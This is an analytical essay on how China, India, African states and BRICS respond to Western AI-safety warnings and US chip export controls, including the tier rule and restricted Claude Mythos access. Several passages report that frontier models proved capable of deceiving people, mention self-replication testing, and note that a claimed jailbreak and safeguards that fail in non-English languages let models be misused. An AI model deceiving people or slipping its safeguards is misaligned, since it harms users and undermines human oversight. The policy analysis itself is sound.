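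Singer and colleagues found in June 2025 that the China AI Safety and Development Association mainly represented China abroad. It did not test models itself, appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and ran its website only in English. Its Chinese name puts development before safety.

The text the association shared at its launch calls for agreement on red lines and for early warning about AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". It also says the world should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The founders therefore accept that some AI should not spread freely, which is also the premise of many Western proposals for restrictions. They want the United Nations as the central forum for these discussions, so their likely disagreement with Washington is over who makes the decisions.

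Singer and colleagues believe that the founders are sincerely worried, but that the government backed them mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions. If so, official support for the association is weak evidence of what China's leaders think about catastrophic risk. Yet China did not need to emphasize catastrophe to join those discussions. France and India had announced similar bodies a month earlier without mentioning that advanced AI might be hard to control.

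The association has since gained an audience in China. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that promotes AI safety.

### Doubts about the technology

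Other Chinese experts think that AI's promoters exaggerate what it can do. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Daniel Fu, 2025) collects many of their remarks. Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, accuses enthusiasts of generalizing from isolated successes (以偏概全). Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed program to build artificial general intelligence, calls the field lively on the surface and chaotic underneath (表面热闹，实质混乱). Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of China's internet regulator, says large models are still some way from being real tools of production. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, complained in 2023 that companies were wasting resources by building one foundation model after another.

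The critics who think today's models are overrated are mostly complaining about China. They blame local governments for copying one another's AI projects, and companies and commentators for overselling the results. Their view gives them a reason to discount predictions of catastrophe, and they could easily agree that Western warnings inflate the danger. But calling those warnings a pretext also means alleging a motive, and none of the remarks Daniel Fu quotes accuses Western scientists of exaggerating AI's power in order to hold China back.

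Daniel Fu calls this skepticism the prevailing consensus, but the evidence for that is a survey of experts published in March 2023, before the first Chinese chatbot came out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that frontier models have since matched or beaten human baselines on some kinds of task. That makes it harder to defend the claim that AI is too weak to be dangerous.

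Many Chinese specialists take a position between Andrew Yao's and the skeptics'. Xue Lan and staff from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent contributed to the 2026 World Internet Conference report, which treats crime, false information and failures in critical systems as the most urgent problems. It defines catastrophic and existential risks as mainly loss of control, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. According to the report, researchers do not yet understand what would trigger such events, so developers should test for dangerous abilities before release and keep the means to shut a system down. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a state-affiliated think tank also accepted that advanced AI might escape control, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely to happen soon.

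### Chinese coverage of four Western essays

The most systematic evidence on how Chinese media treat the warnings is a study published in AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026). A fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI collected 61 mainland Chinese sources about four essays, all of which predict superintelligence within a few years:

- In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should keep its dominance through an AI version of the Manhattan Project. There were 13 Chinese articles about it, some of which appeared a year later because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was doing well.
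- In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence. Only six Chinese articles discussed it.
- In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. It received more than 20 articles.
- In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, sets out the main risks of powerful AI and possible defenses. It also received more than 20.

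Most of the articles had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Total readership was probably over a million for each of the last two essays and in the hundreds of thousands for the others. The coverage came mainly from technology and financial outlets, including popular AI accounts on the messaging app WeChat. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car who are discussing where to eat while the front is already over a cliff.

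The fellow classed 85 percent of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, usually in passing, though it is a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60 percent for sources on *AI 2027* and 18 percent for those on *The Adolescence of Technology*.

Many Chinese writers and editors also removed or softened passages that name China or its Communist Party as an adversary. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". AI Era, a WeChat account, summarized *AI 2027* with a timeline that left out everything about China.

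The neutral coverage of Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's essays is evidence against the idea that most Chinese commentators regard the warnings as a pretext. The essays gave commentators an unusually good opportunity to make that accusation, because Aschenbrenner openly wants American dominance and Amodei is a prominent supporter of chip controls against China. AI Era nevertheless called Amodei "gentle and elegant" and reported the warnings seriously.

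But neutral coverage does not imply agreement, and the cuts weaken the evidence further. Although the originals were freely available in China, anyone who read only an edited version missed the passages that connect the warning to rivalry with China. We can't infer from those readers' calm response how they would have judged the full essay.

The fellow thinks individual writers and editors probably made most of the cuts themselves, without orders from the state, partly out of caution and partly because their readers care more about technology than geopolitics. Self-censorship could also have hidden some suspicion. A Chinese editor risks little by accusing the United States of containment, as Global Times often does. But making that accusation about Amodei's essay would mean repeating what he wrote about the Party, so it is safer not to discuss it.

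The sample is mostly outlets for people who follow technology, so it is weak evidence of what officials or the general public think. Among state-affiliated organizations, only the news outlet The Paper and one think tank took up any of the essays. The study came out in May 2026, so it doesn't cover how Chinese researchers reacted to the dispute over slowing AI development that September.

State media and universities have relayed less provocative warnings. In *Experts examine AI's potential risks*, Xu (2026) covered the Bengio-led International AI Safety Report for China Daily and stressed its call for coordination between countries. Liu and Yuan (2026) summarized the report for Fudan University in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organizations worked on it, which makes it harder to dismiss as an American project.

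### Safety research and company practice

Several Chinese laboratories spend money measuring the dangers of AI, which they would have little reason to do if they thought those dangers were invented. Chinese researchers built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes whether a model will help with chemical, biological or nuclear threats. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Zeng, introduced another set of tests for frontier risks.

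In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a voluntary framework for how developers should respond to the results of such tests. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A model that approaches a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work continues. If it crosses a "red line", for example by making harmful biological agents easier to acquire, the developer may have to restrict further development or release.

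Chinese companies were slower to act. Sheehan found in 2024 that they had published little safety research compared with American companies. That December, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, promised to test models before release and throughout their use. An updated version in July 2025 added the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies joined. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported a new safety department at ByteDance, a staged release of the GLM-5.3 model, and limits on the use of Kimi, another Chinese model, for cyberattacks. Staged releases and limits on use are better evidence of concern than a promise, because a company can lose customers over them.

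Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) has explained its thinking on open-weight models in the most detail. With Concordia AI, it produced the guidelines in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Because developers cannot recall a downloaded model and users can remove its safeguards, Tse and colleagues want developers of open models to act on worrying test results earlier than developers of closed ones. They leave the risk of losing control of AI out of the guidelines because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse.

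The same guidelines list the benefits of openness, including that it spreads the power to build and govern AI "beyond a small set of powerful countries and labs". This concern is behind the exclusion charge, and Z.AI raises it while also taking misuse seriously. The company has a commercial interest in defending open models, but denying the danger altogether would serve that interest more easily.

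Alex Colville of the China Media Project warned in 2025 against reading too much into shared vocabulary. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A national standard published that year lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 promises had helped to write the standard, so by "safety" they may have largely meant political control. Zhang and colleagues agree that current Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and security problems and do less to prevent catastrophes.

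Colville's objection applies much more to general promises than to specific tests. A test of whether a model can copy itself to another computer has no obvious use in censorship. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities without publishing the results. A company gains no credit with foreign governments from tests it doesn't publish, so if the reports are right, DeepSeek probably ran them to find out what its models could do.

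## Objections from developing countries

Developing countries have no common position on AI, and most of them depend on American technology more than China does. India, which spent decades under restrictions on nuclear and missile technology, wants American chips. In February 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that builds technology supply chains outside China's control, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*. Brazil's president has complained about the very rich controlling AI. African countries get much of their AI technology from China, and some would have trouble qualifying for American AI technology.

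These countries could object to two specific American restrictions: the January 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers, and the limited release of the AI model Claude Mythos in 2026.

### How the tiers worked

Washington first aimed its AI chip controls at China. In 2023 it extended them to some Middle Eastern countries because it feared that Chinese institutions would buy or rent chips there. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes the terms on which G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got access to Nvidia chips. After months of negotiation, G42 gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner.

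The Biden administration wanted a general system to replace bargains of this kind. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion put every country into one of three tiers:

- Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost without restriction.
- Most of the world, including India, Brazil and many NATO members, faced limits on how much computing power it could import.
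- China and other countries that Washington regards as adversaries stayed effectively cut off, as they were before.

No African country was among the eighteen. A few, such as Sudan, fell into the lowest tier because they are under American arms embargoes.

A second-tier country could import up to roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Its government could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count toward the limit. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the overwhelming majority of orders fell in this category, especially those from universities and hospitals.

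Companies based in the second tier could also apply for a trusted status if they met security requirements and promised not to use the chips to violate human rights, for example through mass surveillance. An approved company could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that these purchases did not count against the country's allowance. One approved Indian company could have bought more than six times as many chips as all the unapproved buyers in India together, so the caps mattered most to buyers that would not or could not accept American supervision.

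Companies from first-tier countries could build abroad more easily. With a single approval, Amazon, Google or Microsoft could build data centers in most countries, as long as it kept no more than 7 percent of its computing power in any one second-tier country and at least half in the United States.

The rule would also have introduced the first export controls on model weights, the trained parameters of an AI model, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The controls would have applied only to closed models above a size that none had yet reached, and that threshold would have risen as open-weight models, which were exempt, improved.

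### The reasons for the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security defended its first chip controls in 2022 by pointing to the Chinese military. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added that advanced models could help non-experts produce chemical or biological weapons and could support powerful cyberattacks. Scientists who warn of catastrophe worry about the same things. The bureau also cited a 2018 law under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology.

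The rule cited both catastrophic risk and American leadership as reasons to limit what countries such as India and Kenya could buy. Some of the people who warn about catastrophic risk also supported the rule, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who praised its approach in the Wall Street Journal.

American officials said openly that they wanted to decide where companies train frontier models. Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that the AI diffusion rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". The White House called it essential that the world's AI run "on American rails". The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) concluded that the rule implied a two-tiered world order in which a small group of countries dominates the rest, though it predicted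 that the attempt would fail.

Critics of the rule therefore knew this was its aim. The charge of exclusion fits it better than "containment," which is a poor description because most second-tier countries were not American rivals and Washington was offering them tens of thousands of chips. Under the rule, a few countries would build the most capable systems, and the others would buy or rent computing power on terms that Washington set.

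The rule also gave some support to the double-standard charge, because it put no limit on what American developers could build at home. The bureau's best answer would be that models are easier to steal from poorly guarded data centers. That would justify the rule's security requirements, but it would not explain why a well-guarded data center in India counted against a quota when one in Japan did not.

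### Indian and African reactions

India's government responded quietly to the proposed US rule on AI chip exports. Official sources told the news agency PTI that it was evaluating how the rule would affect emerging technologies, according to The Week's *India evaluating impact of proposed US restriction on AI chip export* (2025). In April 2025, officials from both countries met companies, lawyers and researchers. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025), which summarizes the session for Carnegie India, describes the predominant view in India as a worry that the rule would discourage American companies from building data centers there.

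The participants complained that newer chips used up the cap faster, because the bureau measured chips by processing power. An executive from an American chip company estimated that India would reach its cap with about 17,000 next-generation chips.

Even so, Chaudhuri and Mohanty call the reasoning behind the rule sound, since it was meant to stop chip smuggling and keep AI training infrastructure from moving to adversarial countries. They recommended that Washington set the caps by population, use of AI and "friendliness" to the United States. Their proposal would still have Washington rank countries, but with India higher. Some participants suggested a joint statement in favor of open-source models that would help "maintain U.S. leadership".

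A meeting held to attract American investment was unlikely to produce accusations of containment. Indian analysts elsewhere were less enthusiastic. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from a think tank that India's defense ministry funds, observed that the AI Diffusion Rule concentrated AI capability in the first tier of countries and that others would have to align their policies with American export controls to get more computing power. Sahu and Rao (2025), in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000*, treated the rule mostly as a practical problem and set out four ways India could still obtain chips.

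An essay published by Brookings, an American think tank, argues that many African governments would have struggled to meet the licensing conditions. They lack the means to enforce safeguards against biological or nuclear misuse. The bureau also wanted partners whose supply chains did not depend on China, but China is the leading exporter of AI technology to Africa. A country that had accepted Chinese equipment because nobody else offered any could therefore have lost access to American models.

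But few African buyers would have come near the cap of 50,000 chips or needed a license, which was required for orders of more than 1,700. In a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi, which the same essay cites, 1 percent had AI chips on their own premises and 4 percent paid to use them over the internet. The other 95 percent worked on ordinary laptops or with free online tools. Only about half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa had electricity in 2022. Lack of money and electricity held African AI back far more than the rule could have.

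The rule never took full effect. The Trump administration withdrew it on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The second-tier countries had made much the same objection, though a new administration also has political reasons to disparage its predecessor's work.

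Under the new policy, President Trump ordered a program in July 2025 to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to "allies and partners worldwide" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies*, 2025). The program promised developing countries more technology but did not give them more say. The bureau kept the goal of "global AI dominance", and buyers of a complete American package will find it harder to change suppliers later.

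### Brazil and the BRICS statement

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, agreed on a statement about AI at a summit in Rio de Janeiro. The statement's main themes are access and representation, and it is a useful guide to what large developing countries will say together.

The BRICS leaders wrote that all countries have the right "to benefit from, develop, and use AI". They wanted the United Nations at the center of AI governance and warned of a "legitimacy gap" in how countries currently make rules for digital technology. They also objected to technical standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of the market. On chips, they asked only for cooperation to ease access to "critical components".

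Trivium China's *BRICS statement on global AI governance mirrors China’s initiative* (2025) notes that the statement resembles Beijing's own principles, but there are also differences. In 2023 China's foreign ministry condemned "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", and neither phrase appears in the BRICS text. The statement also does not mention the United States or export controls, probably in part because several members were trying to buy American chips at the time. The leaders also said that countries should promote access to AI "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which would allow any of them, including China, to restrict its own exports.

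The leaders promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks" of AI, and mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and fake video. They also asked for prudence in developing artificial general intelligence. Their main fear was that a few actors would control it and other countries would become dependent on them, whereas many Western scientists fear that nobody will be able to control it. In their statement, the leaders called for human oversight of AI but did not discuss how people might lose control of it, or the possibility that AI could help someone build a biological weapon.

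President Lula of Brazil, which hosted the summit, put the complaint more sharply. D'Auria reports in *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few* that Lula said AI must not become a privilege for the few or "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires". This exclusion charge is aimed at the wealthy and has little to do with rivalry between states, since a Brazilian worker could make the same complaint against a Brazilian billionaire.

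### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public because it considered the model too risky for general use. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access so they could find and repair flaws first. cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026) reports that about 40 companies, most of them American, took part at the beginning. ThePrint reported that no Indian bank, government agency or technology company was among them.

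The Indian government took the danger seriously. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman called a meeting with the heads of banks and asked them to take precautions, and the national cybersecurity agency issued an advisory. Officials opened talks with Anthropic and Washington to seek equitable access so that India could protect its critical infrastructure, according to The Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. They also pressed for Anthropic's models to run on servers in India because they did not want banks and telecom networks to rely on systems under foreign jurisdiction, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*.

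This response is hard to reconcile with the pretext charge. Indian officials would have had little reason to alarm their own banks if they had thought Anthropic was exaggerating to favor American companies. They believed the danger was real and objected to being left unprotected against it.

Outsiders gained something from Project Glasswing, because when a participant fixes a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. But an Indian bank also runs code it wrote itself, which no American company was likely to check.

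Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian consultant, made a broader version of India's complaint in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*. Nugraha objects that a few organizations get early warning and time to prepare, while poorer countries with weaker institutions must deal with the consequences later. Nugraha accepts that the most capable models are becoming more dangerous and does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. The article proposes a Digital Non-Aligned Movement, named after the Cold War grouping of states that joined neither bloc, through which developing countries could share warnings and bargain together for access.

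Anthropic widened the program in early June to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including India, according to Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?*. Sources told Metro Vaartha that there were still fewer than ten Indian participants.

Within days they lost access again. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To make sure it complied, the company shut off both models for all customers. It said the government had not given it specific details of the security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order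 limiting foreign access* (2026).

A claimed jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, reportedly triggered the order. *Mythos Blocked* (Chowdhury, 2026), a podcast from India's Economic Times, discussed the order under the subtitle "When AI Becomes a Weapon of State". The subtitle is much closer to an accusation of containment than anything Indian officials said in public.

The order did not single out developing countries. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency also lost access, while some early testers, including the American company Cisco, kept an older preview version. When Washington relaxed the order two weeks later, it started with more than 100 "trusted" American organizations, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*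 (The Business Times, 2026).

The double-standard charge is stronger here than against Anthropic's original decision. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, so nationality is a crude guide to who might misuse a model. Export-control law may explain the choice, since it gives the government much more power over transfers to foreigners than over use by Americans. If so, the available legal tool partly determined who lost access, and Washington may not have intended to hold anyone back, though the result for an Indian bank was the same either way.

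India raised the matter in Washington later in June. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at its IT ministry, said American officials had given an assurance that access, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (Patel, 2026, *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance*). He also said countries should not depend too heavily on any one supplier. By early July the ministry was testing critical software with other frontier models and speeding up work on Indian ones, though it still wanted Mythos 5 (*India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, 2026).

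Some countries were still waiting for access to ordinary AI products. Mbaya (2026) recounts in *The Quiet Competence of Being “Late” to the AI Party* that until September 2026, people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo who tried to open Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, got a notice that it was unavailable in their region. Many used workarounds. The country's digital ministry then announced that Claude was available after official outreach to the company, but neither side explained what had changed. Mbaya had been angry for months about needing approval from a distant company that owed nobody an explanation.

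### More exclusion than containment

In July 2026 governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) describes the session on safety. Scientists warned that frontier models had proved capable of deceiving people. Most delegates from the Global South talked about power and capacity instead. One from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards, and one from South Africa wanted frameworks that reflect conditions in developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister said that when a few places hold most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

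All three, along with Lula and the BRICS leaders, made versions of the exclusion charge. Indian officials also demanded reliable supply. None of them said that anyone had invented the danger, and only the objections to the tiers and to the June order come close to the double-standard charge. Talk of domination or of AI as a weapon came mainly from commentators. On this evidence, containment is a minority theme among developing countries other than China.

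The evidence has a weakness, because governments that want American chips and models have good reason to avoid accusing Washington of anything, and a complaint about representation is a polite way to express a harsher suspicion. India's search for alternatives after June 2026 suggests that it trusted the United States less than its diplomats let on, but a government can distrust a supplier and still believe that AI is dangerous.

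### Whose harms count

Another complaint is about what the word "safety" covers. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee developing Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes two kinds of risk. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as helping with a biological attack or acting outside human control. Deployment risks come from how institutions use a system and can be serious even when the system is weak.

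A credit-scoring program may deny loans to street traders because they have no formal records. A welfare agency may cut off payments automatically and offer no way to appeal. Orembo also cites a United Nations scientific panel that found machine translations confusing antibiotics with insecticides. Tests for frontier risks would miss all of these cases, so a model could pass them and still give a sick person lethal advice in a language its developers had never checked.

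Orembo adds that many safety measures rely on institutions a country may not have. When a British company publishes a report on its model's faults, journalists can investigate and courts can award damages. The same report may change nothing in a country where courts are slow and the data protection authority has no staff.

Orembo calls the concerns about frontier models legitimate and wants international coordination on safety, but objects to the priorities. The objection is stronger if the two kinds of work compete. They do compete for money, expert staff and time at summits, but they don't conflict in principle, because a safeguard that stops someone from making a pathogen protects people in Nairobi as well as in London. Safety institutes should therefore test more things in more places, and Orembo says much the same. Few African Union members could afford to test frontier models alone,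 so Orembo proposes sharing the cost through a regional institute under the Union, which already has a continental AI strategy.

### Why frontier risks may matter most in poorer countries

Some researchers from developing countries think their governments worry too little about advanced AI. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poorer countries have particular reasons to fear systems that match or exceed people at most economically valuable work. Several of these researchers belong to the ILINA Program, which supports African research on AI safety.

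Abungu and colleagues, like Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong, expect AI to make cheap labor less valuable. Companies may bring home and automate the call centers, IT services and factory work they moved abroad. Exporting countries would then lose income, and with it much of their bargaining power. Huang and Yao wanted China to lead the countries left behind, whereas Abungu and colleagues exclude China from their definition of the Global South and count it with the rich countries as a likely winner.

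Abungu and colleagues also expect AI to make wars worse, and regions that already have many wars would suffer most. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Authoritarian governments could use AI to entrench themselves, and people would be easier to manipulate where trust in technology is high. Finally, nobody yet knows how to ensure that the most advanced systems act in line with human values, and they think failure could cause enormous loss of life, "possibly up to human extinction".

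Only that last danger is about losing control of AI. The economic harm could come from systems that work exactly as their makers intend, so someone who doubts the more dramatic warnings could still accept much of the paper. Most of its argument rests on weak institutions, export industries and wars that exist regardless of what AI safety researchers believe. Some contributors have ties to Cambridge, Harvard and other Western centers of AI safety research, which might make a reader suspicious and may explain how they came to the subject.

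Taking the danger of AI seriously strengthens developing countries' complaint about exclusion, because people who may suffer most from a technology have a good claim to influence how others build it. Abungu and colleagues urge those who care about these countries to use whatever leverage they have. The Brookings essay makes a related case for African safety researchers, who need access to models to study them. One of these researchers, Sienka Dounia, told its author that companies had been skeptical of requests for access.

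African governments have begun to build some capacity of their own. Kenya takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and its communications regulator has set up a program to supervise new AI applications. The Brookings essay suggests that African researchers could gain access to more models by offering tests that developers cannot easily run themselves, especially in African languages. Developers mostly test in English, but a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language. Testers who speak Swahili or Hausa could find both mistranslated prescriptions and gaps in the safeguards against requests for help with weapons.

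## The case that the controls serve security, and how US policy bears on it

Supporters of the chip controls include officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, members of Congress from both parties, and some people who warn about AI catastrophes. They give different reasons.

### The defenders' case

The oldest reason for the controls is that the chips would help China's army and its surveillance. The Bureau of Industry and Security repeated this reason when it revised the controls in October 2023. The tier rule of January 2025 was also meant to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

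Other defenders argue that a lead gives developers time to make their systems safe. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be far enough ahead that it can give up part of its lead for this purpose. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also supports restricting chips. A company that is a year ahead of its nearest rival can stop for three months to test a model and still be first, which a company only one month ahead could not do. The argument depends on the leader actually stopping to do such work.

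Many people who warn about AI have no stake in American primacy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that humanity could lose control to systems far more intelligent than people, and argues that American policy makes this more likely. It criticizes the Trump administration for trying to win a race by removing regulation, and says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Someone trying to justify American dominance would be unlikely to argue this. Hinton and Bengio asked for expensive new obligations on big technology companies, many of them American. Sheehan has documented similar warnings by Chinese scientists, some from before the chip controls. This is strong evidence that the danger is not an American invention, but it does not defend the controls, because a person can share the fear and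 oppose the policy.

The controls also cost American companies money. Jin and colleagues note that when Washington required licenses for the H20, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. Jensen Huang, speaking as Nvidia's chief executive in April 2026, said that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). A government that cared only about its chip industry's profits would have let Nvidia sell. But the controls may still have another commercial motive, because American companies that develop AI models may gain when their Chinese competitors lack chips. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

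Beijing also benefits from describing every restriction as containment. In March 2025, reporters asked the foreign ministry about news that US Commerce Department bureaus had banned the Chinese model DeepSeek from government devices. Spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" (Zhou, 2025, *China opposes politicizing trade and tech issues*). Beijing uses the same phrase about chip embargoes, but a rule about which software civil servants may install does almost nothing to hold back Chinese technology. Huang Rihan and Yao Haolong were open about the wider advantage, hoping that China could rally developing countries against an American-led alliance. That the complaint is useful to Beijing is a reason to check each instance of it, though some may still be correct.

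### What officials have said about their aims

The defenders' case is easier to judge alongside US statements and actions. US policy could aim to reduce catastrophic AI risk for everyone, to gain a military advantage, or to gain a commercial one, and there may be other aims. A statement or decision is evidence for one of these aims if it is more likely under that aim than under the others.

Three weeks before the first chip rule, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan gave a speech on technology policy in Washington (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He said the United States had previously tried to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in certain technologies, an approach he called a sliding scale, but that this was no longer enough. For advanced chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

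Sullivan also said that sanctions had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be not only a preventive tool but also "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries and, over time, weakening their forces on the battlefield.

This is the best evidence that the controls are containment in the plain sense of holding back a rival's technology. It is also good evidence of a military aim, and the two are compatible, since a government may hold back a rival because it fears the rival's army. But a purely military aim would usually have a limit, such as the computing power a particular weapon needs, and "as large of a lead as possible" has no limit. Sullivan also spoke of leadership in biotechnology and clean energy, and called America's edge in science and technology both a domestic issue and a national security issue.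 The speech fits a combination of military and economic aims better than either alone.

Sullivan's statement is not evidence of a safety aim, because he did not mention AI escaping human control or helping an amateur make a weapon. He later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition so that it did not become a conflict.

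The Trump administration titled its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. A government seeking military or commercial advantage would be more likely to choose that title than one worried mainly about a danger shared by all competitors. When the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted rented computing in November 2026, it said the government wanted both to have the world adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes and to prevent uses that threaten national security.

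President Trump's own remarks are harder to reconcile with Aschenbrenner's argument that the US needs a lead so that it has time to adopt guardrails. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to alert each other to serious AI incidents, but Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

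### Selling restricted chips for a share of the money

The Trump administration reversed its 2025 halt on H20 sales after three months (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). It is hard to think of anything Washington could have learned about the Chinese army in that time that would justify both decisions. Trade bargaining explains them more easily.

The agreement on the H200 is a clearer case, because the government takes a share of the money. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, Nvidia brings them to the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff, and then sends them to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips go through the United States first. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in the quarter that ended October 25,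 2026. If the tariff applied to the full sale price, it would have raised about $600 million.

The payment does nothing for security, because a chip that could help design a missile is just as useful for that after someone has paid a tariff on it. The government should refuse the sale if it is dangerous, and it has no security reason to charge for the sale if it is harmless. The payment is therefore much more likely if the government wants revenue than if it is pursuing safety or a military lead.

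The decision to permit the sales is less clear. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers only chips already on sale in the United States, and Nvidia has newer, more powerful ones. Letting China buy good chips but not the best resembles the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. A government can sincerely believe that a smaller lead is enough, and that Chinese companies that buy American chips will be slower to develop their own. Huang had lobbied for the change for months, and Nvidia stood to profit, so his support adds little evidence.

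The sales are also evidence against reading US policy simply as containment. A government determined to hold China back whatever the consequences would not have approved ten Chinese companies as customers. Technopolis News reports that the arrangement infuriated the China hawks, who wanted to deprive Chinese laboratories of computing power. People with different aims argue over American policy, and it has changed as one group or another prevailed.

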